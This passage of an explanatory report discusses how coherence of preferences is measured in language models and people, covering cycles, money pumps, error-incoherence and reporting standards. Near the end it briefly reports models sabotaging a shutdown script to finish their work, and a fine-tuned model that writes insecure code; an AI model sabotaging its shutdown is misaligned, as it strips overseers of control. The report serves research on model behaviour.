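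Agranov and Ortoleva found a strong correlation between changing answers when repeats of a question were spread out and changing them when the same question came three times in a row. This result and the correlations among the students each come from a single experiment, so they don't show whether a person's score is stable over months. The link with wealth is indirect evidence that scores are stable, because people build up wealth over many years, and a score that mostly reflected their mood on the day of the test would be unlikely to predict it.

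### Individuals and crowds

Combining the answers of many people can create cycles that no individual's answers contain, as with Condorcet's three voters. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of people with each of the six possible rankings of tea, coffee and water, and everyone answers perfectly consistently. If a different randomly chosen person answers each of the three questions, the answers will form a cycle 25% of the time. Even the majority choices of a large random sample from this population would form a cycle about 9% of the time. A language model with a cycle rate of 5% would look more consistent than this crowd, although it is less consistent than every person in it.

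Pooling answers can also make people look more consistent than they are. If 1,000 people share one ranking and each answers 20% of the questions wrongly, the majority will almost certainly give the correct ranking. Yet each person would, on average, produce cycles in 16% of triples. Researchers should therefore score each person separately and report the range of scores as well as the average.

The relevant comparison for a model is a single person, because a user who asks it to make a series of decisions relies on it as they would on one adviser. This is true even if training on text by millions of people makes the model a kind of crowd.

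### Memory, fatigue and stakes

People can repeat an answer they remember, an advantage that models usually lack because they get each question in a new session. Experimenters try to limit this advantage. Tversky, for example, mixed in irrelevant gambles, and afterward the participants weren't sure whether any pair had come up twice. But memory doesn't guarantee consistency, since some people deliberately varied their answers.

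People also get tired, though Spicer and colleagues found that consistency rose over 200 choices. Fatigue might even contribute to the rise, if tired people turn to simpler rules.

Human participants usually have money at stake. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold for one question, half of the participants still changed their answer within three repetitions, about as many as with the original stakes. A model usually gets nothing from its choice, and it is unclear what would count as a stake for it.

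### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would give people and models the same options in the same format, with the same number of repetitions. Tversky's gambles are famous, so researchers should change the numbers in case the originals were in a model's training data. They should mix the questions with unrelated ones, randomize the order of the options, and apply the same attention check to both groups. Spicer and colleagues, for example, excluded 11 of their 166 participants for too often choosing a clearly worse gamble. If experimenters exclude people who fail such a check but keep models that fail it, the comparison will unfairly favor people.

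Each model should take the test in two ways:

- **With memory:** The model answers all the questions in one conversation and can see its earlier answers. This gives it a more complete record than a person's memory.
- **Without memory:** The model answers each question in a new session. People can't do this, but spreading their sessions over several weeks, as Tversky did, comes closer.

If people's consistency falls between the model's results with and without memory of its earlier answers, differences in memory could explain the gap between people and the model. If the model is more consistent than people even without memory, its advantage can't come from remembering its answers. Researchers should test the model at its usual temperature, then repeat the test at others to see how much temperature affects the results.

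Some participants should also be able to say that they have no preference. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) used repeated choices without forcing people to pick, to separate indifference from learning.

Each person and each model then gets a score. One hundred runs of one model count as one participant, because they all come from the same system. The model's rank among the individual people's scores shows whether its cycle rate is unusual. With only 18 people, a model that was no different from them would have a 1 in 19 chance of getting the lowest cycle rate. Reducing that chance to 1% requires at least 99 people.

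A model's cycle rate can differ from people's without being a problem. When Tversky explained the rule behind the cycles to one participant, the participant called it "a reasonable way to make choices." A low rate does not make a model safe, since a model with fewer cycles than any person could still pursue a harmful goal. Even an ordinary human rate could cause problems in a model that no individual could cause, because every copy may share the same cycle. A trader who found a way to exploit it could then use it against all of the model's users.

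## Why do measures of coherence disagree about the same models?

Measures of coherence disagree about the same models because they test for separate properties, and a model can have one of these without the others. For example, a model can have fewer cycles in its preferences than any person and still contradict an answer it gave the day before.

### Five choosers

A program could settle every choice by a majority vote among the three fixed rankings in Condorcet's paradox. It would always pick tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. Its preferences would be circular, even though it would never change an answer.

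Another program reverses its ranking every night. On Monday it ranks tea over coffee over water, and on Tuesday it ranks water over coffee over tea. A researcher who asks all three questions on one day finds no cycle. One who asks about tea and coffee and about coffee and water on Monday, then about tea and water on Tuesday, always finds a cycle. One who picks a day at random for each question finds cycles in 25% of triples, the same rate as if the program answered by tossing a coin. Chawla and colleagues proposed that language models switch rankings in a similar way, but from one answer to the next.

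A program that tosses a coin wherever it has a preferential gap can still be impossible to exploit if it knows the offers in advance and follows Thornley's rule of refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) endorses Thornley's reply to the money-pump argument for completeness. It adds that many decision theorists don't require complete preferences, only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled in without creating a contradiction.

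Circular preferences can be safe too. A program with the voters' cycle might accept only one swap from any trader. It would pay a cent to swap its tea for water, which it prefers, and then refuse any more swaps.

Finally, a program might rank 50 cities by population in exactly reverse order, so that every answer it gives is wrong. Its ranking would still have no cycles or gaps, and its error-incoherence would be zero because its answers never vary.

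| Program | No cycles | No gaps | Same answer the next day | Safe from money pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes among three fixed rankings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverses its ranking every night | Yes, within a day | Yes | No | Only within a day |
| Has gaps and remembers what it turned down | Yes | No | Not always | Yes |
| Has a cycle but accepts only one swap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks cities in the wrong order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

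The program that reverses its ranking can't be exploited within a single day, but a trader who returns the next day can profit from it. On Monday the program pays a cent to swap water for tea, and on Tuesday it pays another cent to swap back.

### What does follow from what

A few implications do hold, each under its own assumptions:

- A fixed record of choices from a finite list fits some utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a version of this for reward models, which score a language model's responses.
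- A fitted Bradley–Terry model never contains a cycle, because it gives each option one fixed score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) contrasts it with a model that scores pairs of responses and can therefore represent cycles. Researchers who want a cycle rate have to count cycles in the choices themselves, not in the fitted utilities.
- If answers are independent and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, cycles make up at most 25% of triples on average. The rate for a triple is highest when the model picks the top option over the bottom one no more often than the condition requires. It then equals p(1 − p), where p is that probability, and this is never more than a quarter.
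- If the right answers form a ranking and a model answers each comparison once, its cycle rate is at most three times its error rate. Every cycle contains at least one wrong answer, and each triple contains three comparisons. A model that gets 1% of comparisons wrong therefore has cycles in at most 3% of triples, however its errors cluster.
- Circular preferences lead to a certain loss if the agent pays for every swap it prefers and treats each offer as the only one.

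Having few cycles doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The program that ranks cities in the wrong order has no cycles and an error rate of 100%.

### Twelve models and a worse third option

Language models show a similar split. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. All 12 models scored perfectly on monotonicity, since they always favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Transitivity was also high. In the paper's table, 11 models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, although Buchanan and Foster give the lowest score as 0.957.

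The same models did much worse when their choice should not have depended on how the options were presented. When two portfolios are identical, a model that splits its probability 60–40 between them scores 0.8, and one that splits it 100–0 scores 0. Scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.836.

Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals in return and risk. The score is 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which this addition multiplies or divides the odds of choosing one original over the other, so a threefold change scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed about fifteenfold.

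| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model is more transitive but scores lower on the other two tests. Whether coherence appears to increase or decrease with size therefore depends on the test.

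The pattern is more reliable for Qwen than for Llama. Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests with two other wordings, and Qwen3 14B was more transitive and worse on the other two tests every time. Llama 70B was also worse on those two tests in all three wordings, but its small lead in transitivity reversed (0.963 against 1.000) when the prompt presented the portfolios as a compact table.

Across the 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between the scores for identical options and for the third option is only about 0.24. This gives little support to their claim that the two scores vary strongly together, which they suggest is because both failures come from sensitivity to position. Gemma 2 9B treats identical portfolios almost evenly (0.797) but scores 0.327 with a third option, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 on identical portfolios and 0.802 with a third option.

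### How firm preferences can lower a score

The columns differ partly because the scores treat the strength of a preference differently. Transitivity depends only on which option has the higher probability. The third-option score depends on the size of any change in the odds, so the same disturbance lowers the score more when the model's preferences have a larger effect on its choices. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. A disturbance that scores 0.54 at temperature 1 would score 0.24 at temperature 0.5, with no change in the ranking.

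Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same nearly risk-neutral attitude, but made one copy's scores twice as sensitive to differences in value and another's four times as sensitive. Transitivity was perfect in all three, but the third-option score fell from 0.948 at the original sensitivity to 0.857 at double and 0.496 at quadruple. Greater sensitivity alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80 at the highest setting, so the third portfolio must also have changed how that copy valued the other two.

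Training can also push the scores in different directions. A copy of Llama trained to be more risk-averse divided its probability between identical portfolios much more evenly than the original did (0.987 against 0.836). But its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and its third-option score fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

How much these failures matter depends on the choice. A bias between two identical portfolios costs an investor nothing. When one portfolio was better in both return and risk, position did not determine the choice of any of the seven open-weight models in 1,260 pairs of questions. But when a higher return came with more risk, position determined the choice in 14% of the pairs, some of which would matter to an investor.

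### One error rate, two opposite trends

Cycle rates and error-incoherence can move in opposite directions even if only one thing about a model changes. Suppose a model's own ranking of cities matches the answer key, but on each comparison the model departs from that ranking with probability e, independently of its other answers. Its cycle rate is e(1 − e), the same as for a model that misreads questions.

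If a model answers wrongly with probability e, its expected squared error is e and its variance is e(1 − e). The random share of its squared error is therefore 1 − e, which is also its success rate.

If e falls from 0.40 to 0.05, the cycle rate falls from 24% to 4.75%, but the random share of the error rises from 60% to 95%. From correct calculations, one researcher could report that the model has become far more coherent and another that its errors have become far more incoherent. The measures disagree because error-incoherence is the variance, which equals the cycle rate in this example, divided by the error. The error has fallen eightfold while the variance has fallen only about fivefold, so the ratio has risen.

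The result changes if some errors are systematic. Suppose the model's own ranking disagrees with the answer key on a share s of comparisons, perhaps because it puts one large city near the bottom. The cycle rate stays at e(1 − e), since a wrong ranking is still a ranking. The random share becomes

e(1 − e) / (e + s(1 − 2e))

| Departures from its own ranking (e) | Ranking disagrees with the key (s) | Cycle rate | Random share of error |
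|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 24% | 60% |
| 5% | 0% | 4.75% | 95% |
| 40% | 10% | 24% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.75% | 34% |

With systematic disagreement (s) fixed at 10%, both measures improve as the model's noise (e) falls. If s stays constant while e falls from 40% to 5%, the random share rises only when s is below about 3.4%. The random share can also rise from a higher starting s if the systematic errors shrink at the same time. For example, if s fell from 10% to 1% during the same drop in e, the random share would rise from 57% to 81%.

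This could be part of why Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with capability, while Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of larger models are sometimes more random. It can't be the whole reason, because the two studies used different tasks, and a choice between a kayak and a fall in global poverty has no answer key. A falling error rate also can't explain why longer attempts at the same question had more random errors, since they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

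### The same answers scored five ways

Two measures can also disagree about a single set of answers, as the two scores for the ladders in *Incoherent Values?* did. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested for this in the data from the "Hot Mess" paper. They took the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for each of three open-weight families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and compared error-incoherence with four simpler measures:

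- The entropy of a model's answers to a question, which is zero if it always gives the same one.
- How often two answers to the same question disagree.
- How often an answer differs from the model's most common answer to that question.
- How often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but the other four measures were lower for the largest model in all three families. The pattern was the same on GPQA.

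Graham and colleagues trace the difference to the formula that Hägele and colleagues mainly used. When answers are single letters, this formula counts practically all of the error on a question as random if the model's most common answer is correct. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong letter eight times and the right letter once gets 0.125.

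Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker one always gives the same wrong answer to 20 questions and is right on eight of ten attempts at each of the others. Its answers differ from its usual ones 160 times and are wrong 360 times, so its error-incoherence is 44%. The stronger one always gives the same wrong answer to two questions and is right on nine of ten attempts at each of the others. Its answers differ from its usual ones only 98 times, but they are wrong only 118 times, so its error-incoherence is 83%.

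Graham and colleagues conclude that this effect alone could produce the published trend. Their analysis is strong evidence that the largest models vary their answers less than the smallest ones. But Hägele and colleagues asked what kind of failure remains when a model does fail, and the analysis doesn't refute their answer to that question.

### Unclear questions and unimportant choices

Measures also disagree because a coherent model can give conflicting answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues, who added a neutral option to choices about saving the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o picked the neutral option every time. Graham and colleagues also describe models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that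 shutdown took priority.

To exclude such cases, they wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, that had either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an average of only 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they were completely consistent on 71% to 94% of the questions.

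Those 16 included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all three company models that Hägele and colleagues had tested. The same models can therefore make mostly random errors on hard tasks while rarely contradicting themselves on clear questions.

The test can detect severe incoherence. A version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code held about 2.4 positions per question and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. But Graham and colleagues chose the questions by their own judgment, and they acknowledge that their choices may favor models whose training covered similar topics. They do not treat a low score as proof that a model is coherent.

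### What a study has to state

Readers can compare two verdicts on coherence only if they know what each study measured. A study should report:

- The system it tested, including the model version, temperature, standing instructions and reasoning setting. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain itself before choosing, its estimated odds of picking the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1.
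- The options, how the prompt described them, and any goal it set. *Sparks of Rationality* set a goal in two of its four tests but not necessarily in the others, so its scores may describe a model under different instructions.
- The number of draws, the wordings, the order of the options, and how the researchers combined them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about a tax in nine scenarios. When the question was how high the tax could be, Claude Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year. In a yes-or-no vote, it approved $3,000 every time, even though the vote assumed a lower income.
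- The target, if the measure needs one. This could be an answer key, an assigned goal or a list of safe answers, and the study should state who chose it.
- The time span, including whether the answers came from one session or many. Without it, nobody could tell whether a cycle came from circular preferences or from a ranking that changed overnight.
- The error rate, with bias and variance listed separately.
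- The score of a random chooser under the same rules. Claude 4.5 Haiku was circular on 14.3% of the triples that Buchanan and Foster scored, where chance is 50%. If the options came in random order, that would be only about 5% of all triples, where chance is 25%.
- The scores of individual people on the same test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) collected human answers to its questionnaires for this purpose, so that readers could compare a model's consistency with that of the average person.
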